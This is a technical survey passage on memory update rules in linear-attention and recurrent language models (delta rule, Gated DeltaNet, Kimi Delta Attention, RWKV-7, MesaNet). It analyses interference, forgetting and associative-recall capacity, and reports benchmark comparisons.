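The order of the pairs affects the final matrix under the delta rule, but not under the additive rule. If the delta rule writes the three pairs of the table at $\beta = 1$, starting with the key $(0.6,0.8)$, the later writes to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ clear both directions of the plane in turn, and the final state is the original matrix $S$. A read with $(0.6,0.8)$ then returns $(0.4,3.0)$, as if the head had never written to that key. More generally, $d_k$ writes at $\beta = 1$ to mutually orthogonal keys erase everything stored before them.

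Writes with random keys erase old content more gradually. In the random-key model of the previous section, each later write multiplies the share of an old value that can still be retrieved by $1-\beta/d_k$ on average. With $d_k = 128$ and $\beta = 1$, half of the value is gone after about 88 writes and 94% after 350. An additive memory of this size identifies over 99% of 350 random pairs, so the full-strength delta rule should do worse on the early pairs in a list with distinct, random keys. However, the delta rule's interference stays bounded. For unit-length values, the squared length of the interference approaches $\beta/(2-\beta)$, which is at most 1, while under the additive rule it grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

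Stored values last longer when writes are weaker. At $\beta = 0.1$, an old value takes almost 900 writes to lose half its strength, but the first write to an empty key stores only a tenth of the value. In this model, the delta rule keeps recent associations accurate but degrades older ones, and the write strength sets how far back the accurate associations go. Trained keys can do better than random ones if they point in separate directions for different items and in the same direction each time an item repeats.

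### Keys that recur with new values

Schlag and colleagues compared the delta rule with the additive rule and two versions of an older update rule from their own group on a synthetic task that requires overwriting. The model received 40 key-value pairs, drawn with replacement from 20 keys and 20 values, so each key occurred twice on average. It then had to return the value most recently paired with a queried key. The feature map had enough room for all 20 keys, so overload could not explain a failure. In the published learning curves, the delta rule has the lowest loss and the additive rule clearly fails. The delta rule also performed best at every size in further runs with 20 to 200 distinct keys and twice as many pairs as keys.

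The additive rule could not have solved this task with any trained vectors. Each write depended only on its own pair, so the sum was the same whichever value came last. A deep language model is less constrained because its keys can depend on context, so a second mention of an object can receive a different key from the first. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to overwrite with the delta rule when the task requires it, but a language model may handle updated facts in another way.

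The delta rule also helped on real text. Schlag and colleagues trained 16-layer models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. In the smaller of two configurations, the additive rule scored 38.3, the delta rule 35.5 and softmax attention 34.1. In the larger one, the scores were 33.0, 31.5 and 29.6. These models had more tokens in their context than dimensions in their keys. The delta rule also improved models with enough dimensions for the whole context, so it must do more than relieve overload.

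The difference was much larger when the models carried their state from one training segment to the next instead of resetting it. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta model's was 29.4. Transformer-XL, a softmax model that caches earlier activations between segments, scored 30.1 with about eight times as much state as the delta model, and 65.5 with the same amount. The additive model's high perplexity fits the prediction that its interference grows without limit, but the magnitude of its state also grows, and the comparison does not separate the two problems.

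Training was slow to scale up because each write depends on a read of the state just before it. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues got around this by using a compact representation for products of matrices of the form $I - \beta k k^\top$, which lets a graphics processor handle a whole chunk of tokens with a few large matrix products. Their 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet, trained on 100 billion tokens, reached lower perplexity than Mamba and gated linear attention, two recurrent designs that fade old content but do not correct it.

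### Storing the best fit to all pairs

The delta rule reduces the error on one pair at a time. Wang and colleagues start from the best possible linear memory, the matrix that minimises the total squared error over all the pairs so far,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert v_i - S k_i\rVert^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression with keys as inputs and values as targets. Once the keys span all $d_k$ dimensions, the solution is

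$$S = G_t H_t^{-1}, \qquad G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top, \qquad H_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top .$$

$G_t$ is the additive rule's state, and $H_t$ records how the keys overlap. The additive rule omits the inverse of $H_t$, which changes the result unless the keys are orthonormal. The delta rule avoids computing an inverse by taking one gradient step on each new key-value pair.

The full solution predicts much less interference than either rule. If no key is a linear combination of the others, it returns every stored value exactly, even when the keys overlap heavily. Take a memory with only the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Multiplying the query $(1,0)$ by $H^{-1}$ gives $(1,-0.75)$, the query that isolated the first value in the previous section. The original query doesn't have to account for the other key, because $H$ supplies that information. The delta rule approaches the same result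 only if the pairs recur. When these two pairs alternate at full strength, each write leaves an error at the other key that is 0.6 times the length of the error it just corrected.

With more than $d_k$ pairs, some error generally remains, and the least-squares solution spreads it across the pairs to minimize the total squared error. The last row of the table is this solution for the three pairs. The half-strength write gives the same result because the first two keys were at right angles and the state already stored their values exactly.

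Minimizing total error can give the wrong result when a new value should replace an old one. If the key $(1,0)$ occurs once with $(2,1)$ and once with $(0,4)$, the least-squares memory returns the average, $(1,2.5)$, in either order. It would fail Schlag and colleagues' repeated-key task for the same reason as the additive rule. Wang and colleagues showed the problem in a simulation where several layers, without any trained weights, predicted each next step of a 64-dimensional process. The process ran for 256 steps, and its behaviour changed after the first quarter. Least squares kept making large errors after the change because the old pairs counted as much as the new ones. Softmax attention adapted quickly. Linear attention did worst, as the theory predicts for strongly correlated keys.

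MesaNet puts the least-squares memory into a language model. Each head carries both $G_t$ and $H_t$ and computes

$$o_t = G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that keeps the inverse well defined. The layer also has a forget gate, so recent pairs can count for more. It finds $(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$ approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate step by step. Each step costs about as much as a linear-attention read, and with no steps at all the layer reduces to gated linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues normally used 30 steps, but stopping once the error was small enough gave equal results with about nine on average. When $d_k = d_v$, the second matrix doubles the size of the state.

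MesaNet and its competitors were trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, with the same surrounding architecture and a separately tuned learning rate for each. At one billion parameters, MesaNet reached a perplexity of 11.49 on Wikipedia text, compared with 11.73 for DeltaNet and 11.77 for gated linear attention. The next table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks that require a model to find information in its input text.

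| Model | 400 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| DeltaNet | 35.2% | 40.5% |
| MesaNet | 39.3% | 41.8% |
| Transformer | 50.0% | 52.3% |

MesaNet closed just over a quarter of DeltaNet's recall gap to the transformer at the smaller size and about a ninth at the larger, and its bigger state may account for part of that improvement. If the main obstacle to recall were interference that a better linear fit can remove, MesaNet should have come close to the transformer. The delta rule also had no consistent advantage over gated linear attention on these benchmarks.

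The matrices $H_t + \Lambda$ offer a partial explanation. Von Oswald and colleagues measured their condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. In each layer, it grew with text length in only one or two heads and stayed fairly low in the others. A low condition number means the matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so its inverse hardly changes the direction of the query. In most heads, the least-squares correction therefore had little to remove.

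### The write strengths that training selects

The write strength can make the delta rule average values or replace them. If one key recurs with different values, strengths of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on make it return their exact average, while a strength of 1 each time makes it return the latest value. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, examined what models learn when averaging is better. Their models read the labelled rows of a table as a sequence and predict the class of a new row. The order of the rows carries no information, so the last row should have no more weight than the first.

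In a DeltaNet with 12.5 million parameters, trained on synthetic tables of up to 1,000 rows, the average write strength declined along the sequence. This decline agrees with the theory of stochastic gradient descent, in which an estimate can settle only if the steps shrink. The model had no explicit information about position, so the later layers must have inferred it from what the earlier layers computed.

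The learned schedule did not extend well beyond the training length. DeltaNet's predictions got worse once tables were more than two to four times as long as those in training, and the decline was sharper than for additive linear attention. Models trained on tables of up to 64,000 rows used lower write strengths late in the sequence, especially in the deeper layers, and performed better on long tables. They were also trained on far more data, so this comparison alone does not establish why they performed better.

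Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Schnurr and colleagues multiplied each learned write strength by $256/(t+256)$, where $t$ is the position in the sequence, and trained the model with this factor. The factor is about 0.2 at row 1,000 and 0.002 at row 128,000. With it, DeltaNet kept improving beyond 1,000 rows and got only slightly worse at much greater lengths. Excessive late writes were therefore a major cause of the failure. They were not the only cause, because additive linear attention, which has no write strength, also got worse on long tables. A different schedule may work better for text, where later statements often supersede earlier ones.

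The state matrices of a trained DeltaNet could hold a better solution than its delta writes produced, so their size was not the limiting factor. Schnurr and colleagues froze the model's weights and adjusted only the state matrices by gradient descent, training the model to predict the labels of the rows in its context. On five real datasets with between about 71,500 and 150,000 rows, this raised the average ROC-AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking) from 0.861 with the ordinary delta writes to 0.890, above the 0.879 of softmax attention.

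That better solution was not simply the least-squares fit. Schnurr and colleagues also trained a model in which each layer computed a regularised least-squares state directly. It remained stable on long tables but averaged 0.803 on 38 real datasets, compared with 0.814 for DeltaNet with decaying writes, in a version where every query reads the final state. The state that best fits a layer's own keys and values can therefore be worse for the network's final prediction.

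## How do forget gates and separate erase keys change what is kept?

The delta rule erases old content only at the key of the current token. If a text moves to a new subject, whatever a head stored about the old one stays in the state until later keys happen to overlap with it. A forget gate can clear such content without a matching key. In its simplest form, it multiplies the whole state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before an additive write:

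$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top .$$

Each write then reaches a later token multiplied by all the gates in between:

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\Big)\, v_i k_i^\top .$$

With a constant gate $\alpha$, an association has strength $\alpha^m$ after $m$ more tokens, so its half-life is $\ln 2 / (-\ln \alpha)$ tokens. A gate of 0.99 halves a memory in about 69 tokens, and a gate of 0.999 in about 693.

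### One rate or many

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the update rules of recurrent language models side by side. In RetNet (2023), each head multiplies its old state by a single factor that stays fixed after training. Mamba-2 also uses one factor per head, $\alpha$, but computes it from the current token. A Mamba-2 head can therefore keep its content through filler, with $\alpha$ near 1, and clear it where a new document begins, with $\alpha$ near 0.

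Gated linear attention and RWKV-6 compute a separate rate for each key channel, which means for each column of the state:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad D_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is now a vector with $d_k$ entries. RWKV-5 used a fixed rate for each channel. It was also the first version of RWKV with a matrix state. RWKV-4 carried two vectors, a fading sum of weighted values and a fading sum of the weights, whose ratio is an average of past values. No query could pick one value out of that average, so the key-value account applies to RWKV only from version 5 on.

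Separate decay rates for each channel make forgetting selective only if the keys line up with the channels. In the small memory that stores $(2,1)$ at the key $(1,0)$ and $(-1,3)$ at $(0,1)$, channel rates of 1 and 0.5 keep the first association whole and halve the second, whereas a single rate would shrink both equally. But if an association is stored at $(0.6,0.8)$, its key becomes $(0.6,0.05)$ after four such steps, so almost all of what remains is in the first channel. Old associations therefore end up mostly in the channels that decay slowly, where their keys overlap more.

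### When forgetting helps recall

Decay limits interference, because the older associations that cause it fade too. In the random-key model with a constant gate, the squared length of the interference, relative to that of a newly written value, approaches $\alpha^2/((1-\alpha^2)\,d_k)$. For $d_k = 128$, the interference is 0.62 times as long as a new value at $\alpha = 0.99$ and 1.97 times as long at $\alpha = 0.999$.

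The value that a query seeks also fades, however. Suppose the pair lies $m$ tokens back in a text of $N$ tokens. Its squared strength relative to the interference is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha^{2m}\,(1-\alpha^2)}{1-\alpha^{2N}} .$$

Lowering $\alpha$ slightly below 1 raises this ratio if $m$ is less than $N/2$, but any decay lowers it if $m$ is greater. In this model, forgetting therefore helps a head retrieve pairs from the more recent half of a text and makes earlier pairs harder to retrieve. In a very long text, the best half-life for a pair $m$ tokens back is about $1.4m$ tokens. No single fixed decay rate suits both near and distant pairs, but a network can cover a range of distances by giving its heads different rates.

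### Decay and correction in one rule

Peng and colleagues call decay "a blunt tool" because it cannot remove only the values stored at particular keys. Gated DeltaNet combines it with the delta rule, which can. The head first fades the state, then reads it at the current key and writes the difference:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top = \alpha_t S_{t-1} E_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top ,$$

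where $E_t$ is again the delta rule's erasure matrix, $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$.

If the same key-value pair occurs again after its stored value has faded, the difference between the incoming value and the stored one is the part that has been lost. A full-strength write then restores the value to its original length.

Unrolling the recurrence gives the fate of every write:

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta_i v_i k_i^\top \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\,(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top),$$

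with the factors in order from left to right. The number $\alpha_j$ shrinks the old association as a whole. The matrix $I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top$, the delta rule's erasure, removes a share $\beta_j$ of the old key's component along $k_j$. All these factors act on the key side. The old value $v_i$ stays attached, but to a key that has become shorter and may point elsewhere.

Suppose the state stores only the value $(2,1)$ under the key $(1,0)$, and the next token writes with the key $(0.6,0.8)$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. The delta factor changes the old key to $(0.64,-0.48)$, and the gate shrinks it to $(0.576,-0.432)$. A read with $(1,0)$ now returns 0.576 times the old value, and a read with the new key returns none of it, as intended. But a read with $(0,1)$, which returned nothing from this association before, returns $-0.432$ times the old value. The gate slightly reduces this side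 effect but cannot prevent it.

The forget gate and the delta rule's erasure both shorten memory. With random keys, the delta rule alone retains an average fraction $1-\beta/d_k$ of old content per write, and the gate reduces this to $\alpha(1-\beta/d_k)$. For $d_k = 128$ and $\beta = 1$, the half-life is 39 tokens at $\alpha = 0.99$ and 78 at $\alpha = 0.999$. A gate of 0.999 alone would give 693 tokens, so at that value the delta rule causes most of the forgetting. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 with the same gate raises the half-life to 389 tokens. A high forget gate therefore keeps old content for long only if most tokens write weakly or to keys that overlap little with the old one.

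*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) compares the combined rule with decay alone in 1.3-billion-parameter recurrent models with equal state sizes, trained on 100 billion tokens in texts of about 4,000 tokens. The recall tests are needle tests from the RULER benchmark, in which a sentence that pairs a key with a value is hidden in long filler text and the model must then return the value. On the easiest test at about 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet, which uses the combined rule, found the value in 97.6% of cases, and Mamba-2, which uses decay alone, found it in 55.8%. With several needles at 4,000 tokens, the scores were 27.8% and 21.4%. The two layers differ in more than the delta rule, so the rule may not account for the whole gap.

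Evidence that the delta rule needs decay is weaker. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, plain DeltaNet reached a lower validation loss than Gated DeltaNet in all four matched settings, with and without softmax layers and under two optimisers. The largest difference was 2.334 against 2.397. Each result comes from a single run of a model with about 350 million parameters, and loss on ordinary text does not directly measure recall. Imanol Schlag co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 paper that introduced the delta rule to these models.

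### How much survives over thousands of tokens

Because Gated DeltaNet's gates are single numbers, they can be factored out of the unrolled product, leaving one decay factor and one matrix for all the delta-rule erasures. *SpectralShift* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to measure how much of the state survives over a given distance. It computes the singular values of the full product between two tokens and counts the directions that keep at least $1/e$, or 37%, of their strength. Over 6,535 tokens, the gates must average at least 0.99985 for a direction to keep that much, even if no later write touches it.

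Liu and colleagues counted these directions between a needle and the answer 6,535 tokens later, in a Gated DeltaNet model without softmax layers. They then rescaled the weights that compute the forget gates and counted again.

| Measurement over 6,535 tokens | Original gates | Rescaled gates |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving directions, all heads | 1,036 | 1,308 |
| Heads with at least one | 18 | 22 |
| Share of the needle's key in surviving directions | 10% | 15% |
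| Average needle score | 8.6 | 32.9 |

The third row measures squared length, averaged over heads. Even after the change, most of the needle's key lay in directions that would not last until the question. In a test over 26,195 tokens, the score similarly rose from 10.1 to 30.5. Changing the gates therefore improved recall, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having more directions that last and how much came from writing more of the needle into them.

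The same idea helps a model adapt to longer texts. Liu and colleagues shrink the differences among the gate weights by the square root of the ratio between old and new text lengths, and lower the weights' learning rate by the same factor. After 10 billion tokens of further training at 32,000 tokens per text, the RULER score at that length was 45.8, compared with 40.6 for ordinary training. The average on general benchmarks was slightly lower, at 53.1 against 54.3.

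### Kimi Delta Attention: a rate for each key channel

Kimi Delta Attention replaces Gated DeltaNet's single gate with one gate per key channel:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t E_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top ,$$

where $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of these gates and $E_t$ is the same erasure matrix as in Gated DeltaNet.

The memory can now keep some columns for a long time and clear others quickly, while still correcting the value at the current key. Since the decay matrix $D_t$ generally does not commute with the delta factor, the unrolled product no longer splits into separate decay and erasure terms. The order in which decay and erasure are applied therefore affects what remains of an old key.

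In the comparison by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the finer gate had no consistent effect on recall. When the model had to retrieve a long, unpredictable value, accuracy at 2,000 tokens was 63.2% with the finer gate and 54.2% with Gated DeltaNet, but at 4,000 tokens it was 26.2% with the finer gate and 60.6% with Gated DeltaNet. On the easiest test at 8,000 tokens, the finer gate scored 70.6% and Gated DeltaNet 97.6%. Over six recall tasks on real text, the finer gate averaged 28.7% and Gated DeltaNet 28.1%. Some of these differences may be noise, since Gated DeltaNet scored higher at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000 on the long-value test.

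*Linear Attention Architectures* gives clearer evidence for the finer gate in language modeling. Models with this gate had the lowest validation loss in all four settings, between 0.03 and 0.11 below Gated DeltaNet's, but they trained noticeably more slowly.

### RWKV-7: separate keys for erasing and writing

RWKV-7 reads and erases at one key and writes at another:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(D_t - \hat\kappa_t\,(a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)^\top\big) + v_t \tilde{k}_t^\top .$$

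Here $\hat\kappa_t$ is the removal key, scaled to length one, and $\tilde k_t$ is the replacement key. The vector $a_t$ holds a rate between 0 and 1 for each key channel. The head reads the old state at $\hat\kappa_t$ and subtracts the result along the same key, more strongly in channels where the rate is higher.

The layer computes both keys by multiplying each channel of the same vector $k_t$ by a separate number, which limits the directions the keys can take. The removal key's multipliers are trained constants. Peng and colleagues report that they range from about $-5.3$ to $9.4$ in practice, so some channels change sign. For the replacement key, each multiplier is $1 + (a-1)\rho$, where $a$ is the channel's erase rate and $\rho$ is a trained number. When $\rho = 0$, the channel writes at full strength regardless of its erase rate, and when $\rho = 1$, it writes and erases at the same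 rate.

If $k_t = (0.6,0.8)$ and the removal multipliers are 1 and 0, the normalized removal key is $(1,0)$. With no decay and $a_t = (1,1)$, the head deletes the value at $(1,0)$ and writes the new one at $(0.6,0.8)$. The plain delta rule would read and correct the state at $(0.6,0.8)$. However, because the multipliers are fixed after training, the layer cannot select for each token which unrelated association to erase.

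RWKV-7 also limits how fast a channel can fade. Its decay factors lie between 0.545 and 1, so decay alone needs at least eight tokens to reduce a channel to 1% of its strength. Peng and colleagues chose this range partly for stable training. They also report better ablation results with the separate keys and the channel-wise rate, but RWKV-7 introduced these alongside other architectural changes, so its overall gains are weak evidence for the benefit of any one change.

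### Gated DeltaNet-2: separate gates for erasing and writing

In the delta rule, one number $\beta_t$ sets both how much old content to remove and how much new content to store. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces it with an erase gate $b_t$, which has one entry per key channel, and a write gate $w_t$, which has one per value channel:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t\,\big(I - (b_t \odot k_t)\,k_t^\top\big) + (w_t \odot v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

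The head reads the decayed state at $b_t \odot k_t$, subtracts the result from the gated value, and writes the difference at $k_t$. If every entry of both gates equals $\beta_t$, the rule reduces to Kimi Delta Attention. With $b_t = 0$ and $w_t = 1$, the head adds a new value without removing the old one. With $b_t = 1$ and $w_t = 0$, it deletes the old value without storing a replacement. The ordinary delta rule can do this only if the token's value vector is zero.

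Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the parts of the rule in 1.3-billion-parameter models. In two variants, they averaged one gate over its channels. In a third, they removed the read and subtraction, leaving an additive memory with decay, and used the erase gate to weight the query instead. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Variant | One needle, 4,000 tokens | Unpredictable value, 2,000 tokens | Several needles, 4,000 tokens | Real-text recall |
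|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 93.0 | 89.8 | 37.8 | 29.9 |
| Single write gate | 92.1 | 84.6 | 35.2 | 29.5 |
| Single erase gate | 90.6 | 71.4 | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| No delta correction | 85.4 | 72.1 | 30.9 | 29.1 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 89.0 | 63.2 | 28.0 | 28.7 |

Removing the correction lowers needle scores by 7 to 18 points, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues take as evidence for the delta rule. But the variant with a single erase gate, which keeps the correction, beats the variant without the correction only on the first test. So much of the benefit seems to depend on correcting some key channels more than others. On real text, all the differences are small.

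These recall results come only from the layer's developers at Nvidia, at a modest scale. In their larger comparison, which used 31.6-billion-parameter hybrids, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 1.4 points higher on average than Kimi Delta Attention, but the tests covered knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, with no separate test of recall. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Gated DeltaNet-2 had a higher validation loss than both Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention in all four settings. This contradicts the developers' perplexity results, although the paper's models were smaller and trained on less text.

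### Erasing at an independent address

All the delta-based rules so far derive the erase key from the write key. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, compute a separate erase address $e_t$, of length one, and an erase strength $\gamma_t$ from each token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t\,(I - \gamma_t e_t e_t^\top)(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

The middle factor is a gradient step that moves the value stored at $e_t$ toward zero. If a text reassigns a variable or ends a topic, the head can delete the outdated association while storing something unrelated. In the small memory, $e = (1,0)$ and $k = (0,1)$ at full strength would clear the first value and replace the second in one step. The erasure comes before the write because erasing afterward could remove part of what the token has just stored.

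Li and colleagues trained hybrids with one softmax layer for every three recurrent ones. After training on 400 billion tokens, the 25-billion-parameter version averaged 49.4% on six general benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for Kimi Delta Attention. After 80 billion more tokens of longer texts, its lead shrank from 1.1 points to 0.2 (58.5% against 58.3%). On RULER, it led at lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and scored close to the other recurrent rules from 32,000 to 128,000. The softmax layers can also retrieve needles, so these scores do not measure the recurrent memory alone.

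However, when Li and colleagues tested the memory directly by reading old values back with their original write keys, Kimi Delta Attention recovered the values better than the model with independent erasure. They regard independent erasure as a way to clean up the state and acknowledge that it reduces this kind of recall. The associative-memory account predicts the loss, since any additional erasure removes part of every old association whose key overlaps with $e_t$. The erasure can still improve predictions if those associations are no longer useful.

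Gate measurements suggest that the model uses the separate erase key in heads where decay is weak. In heads that keep at least 90% of their content per token, erasure at this key accounts for 69% of total gate strength, about three times the share of the correction at the write key. Gate strength does not measure how much content is removed, because even a strong erasure removes nothing where the state stores nothing.

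The erase address also tends to avoid what the current token reads. On average, the learned erasures changed the current read by 6.4% of its length, compared with 14.3% for erasing along random directions and 22.3% for erasing at the write key. This would be expected if the layer removed outdated content and spared content in use, but also if the erase address pointed to directions that hold little content. Li and colleagues did not trace individual erasures to better predictions.

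Gupta, Das and Gupta (2026), in *The Query Knows What to Forget*, use the query to find content to remove. They start from Gated DeltaNet-2 and replace its erase key $b_t \odot k_t$ with

$$b_t \odot k_t + \lambda\, d_t ,$$

where $d_t$ is the part of $b_t \odot q_t$ at right angles to $k_t$, and $\lambda$ is a trained number below 0.25. The head reads old content along $d_t$ but subtracts it along $k_t$. It therefore leaves the original content in place and writes a cancelling copy at the current key. The current read changes by $-\lambda\,(k_t \cdot q_t)\,S_{t-1}D_t d_t$, so if the query and key are at right angles, the correction has no immediate effect on it.

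Gupta and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models on texts of 2,048 tokens, twice for each design. On the easiest needle test at about 16,000 tokens, the correction raised accuracy from 21.8% to 39.8% in one run and from 21.2% to 59.8% in the other. Replacing the query with a fixed random direction gave 22.0% and 47.0%, so in the second run a direction unrelated to the query produced about two-thirds of the gain.

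Gupta and colleagues also switched the correction off in the trained models, and the results cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. In one model, accuracy at 16,000 tokens fell from 65.6% to 55.0%, still far above that of the models trained without the correction. In the other, changing the correction's strength had little effect at any length. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the correction's effect on the other weights during training. Part of it could also plausibly be due to chance, since there were only two runs of each small model.

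### The update rules compared

In the table, "read" means the value that the old state returns at the given key. The models read the state after any decay, except for RWKV-7, which reads it before decay.

| Rule | What decays | What is erased | What is written |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | Whole state, fixed rate | Nothing | $v$ at $k$ |
| RWKV-5 | Each key channel, fixed rate | Nothing | $v$ at $k$ |
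| Mamba-2 | Whole state, rate from the token | Nothing | $v$ at $k$ |
| Gated linear attention, RWKV-6 | Each key channel, rate from the token | Nothing | $v$ at $k$ |
| DeltaNet | Nothing | Share $\beta$ of the read at $k$ | $\beta v$ at $k$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | Whole state, rate from the token | Share $\beta$ of the read at $k$ | $\beta v$ at $k$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Each key channel, rate from the token | Share $\beta$ of the read at $k$ | $\beta v$ at $k$ |
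| RWKV-7 | Each key channel, rate from the token | Read at $\hat\kappa$, subtracted along $a \odot \hat\kappa$ | $v$ at $\tilde k$ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | Each key channel, rate from the token | Read at $b \odot k$, subtracted along $k$ | $w \odot v$ at $k$ |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | Each key channel, rate from the token | Share $\gamma$ of the read at $e$, then share $\beta$ of the read at $k$ | $\beta v$ at $k$ |
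| Query-derived erasure | Each key channel, rate from the token | Read at $b \odot k + \lambda d$, subtracted along $k$ | $w \odot v$ at $k$ |

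## How much do trained models recall, and why do they recall less than they could?

Recurrent language models can predict ordinary text about as well as softmax-attention models and still be much worse at looking things up in it. One possible reason is that the state is full, so interference hides the value a query should retrieve. Another is that the layer controls writing and erasing poorly, so it keeps filler and loses what later tokens need. A third is that ordinary text may reward recall too rarely during training for the layer to learn it. Experiments can partly separate these causes. If a model recalls much more after extra training with the same state size, the state was not the limit. If changing a trained model's gates restores recall, the gates were the problem.

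### Models trained only to recall

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Johan Lindqvist and Antonio Orvieto measured recall in isolation with multi-query associative recall (MQAR). In their version, each sequence starts with a list of key-value pairs. The rest of the sequence is a repeated filler token, except at scattered positions where a key from the list appears again and the model must output its value. Every sequence has new random pairs, so the model cannot store the answers in its trained weights. A convolution over the last four tokens combines each key and its value at one position, so a single recurrent layer can do the task.

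With the smaller of two vocabularies, plain linear attention and DeltaNet both recalled about one pair for every 32 state entries, matching the rule given earlier. Layers with forget gates learned more slowly but approached the same numbers. Softmax attention solved every setting tested.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then held the state size fixed and varied the rest of the model. Their versions had 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters, 1 to 16 heads, and keys a quarter to four times as long as the values. Most versions with the same state size retrieved about the same number of pairs. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided layouts with few heads.

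These results can be compared with the capacity theory through a rough calculation, which does not come from the paper. Write $|S|$ for the state size. The noise in each score is about $\sqrt{n/|S|}$, however the entries are divided among heads. If the model chooses among $M$ possible values instead of the $n$ stored ones, the highest wrong score reaches the correct score of 1 when

$$n = \frac{|S|}{2\log M}.$$

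Half of the tokens serve as keys and half as values, so $M$ is 4,096 for the smaller vocabulary and 16,384 for the larger. This gives loads of $|S|/16.6$ and $|S|/19.4$ pairs. About half of the queries succeed at these loads because the correct scores scatter evenly around 1, so the model would retrieve about $|S|/33$ and $|S|/39$ pairs. The measured counts are $|S|/32$ and $|S|/36$.

The theory thus correctly predicts that capacity grows in proportion to state size, falls slightly with a larger vocabulary and does not depend on the head layout. The constants agree partly by luck, because the formula overstates the highest of a few thousand random scores. A more exact calculation gives a capacity of about $|S|/25$ for the smaller vocabulary, so the trained keys seem to be no better than random ones at this load. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a similar law for another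 recurrent model, in which accuracy follows a normal curve with its midpoint at about $\sqrt{2\log V}$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested their rule on a layer as large as those in their language models, with 131,072 state entries. The rule predicts that a layer of this size can retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on gradually longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

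The DeltaNet result also suggests that the layer learned to limit how much it erases. With random keys, half of an old value survives 4,096 later writes only if the write strength is about 0.02. The trained layer presumably either writes this weakly or divides the pairs among its heads so that each stores fewer.

### The same state size in a language model

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models with 20 layers and about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They compared softmax attention with four recurrent layers, keeping the rest of the architecture the same. To find places in ordinary text where recall would help, they looked for pairs of adjacent tokens that were rare in the training data but had already occurred in the same context. For instance, if an article has introduced a chemist called Ilse Varga, a model can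 complete a later "Ilse" by looking up what followed it before. Tokens that complete such a pair made up 1.7% of the held-out text.

The loss in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, measured in nats. The softmax column shows the loss itself, and the other columns show differences from it. The last two rows cover the second mention of any rare token, split by whether the token before it was the same as at the first mention.

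| Tokens predicted | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except repeated rare pairs | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Repeated rare pair, under 512 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Repeated rare pair, 512 or more back | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Rare token after a new token, 512 or more back | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
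| Rare token after the same token, 512 or more back | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

On most text the five models are nearly equal. The recurrent models do worse when the answer is far back in the text and the preceding token supplies an exact cue. A difference of 0.46 nats means the probability of the correct token is typically about 37% lower. *Memory by Design* (2026) reports a similar test on models trained on Wikipedia text, in which softmax attention again did best.

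Interference alone does not easily explain why the gap grows with distance, because in an additive memory it affects old and recent pairs equally. DeltaNet's gap on repeated pairs almost quadruples beyond 512 tokens, even though the model has no forget gate. Later writes that erase older pairs could produce this pattern, as could a learned preference for nearby text.

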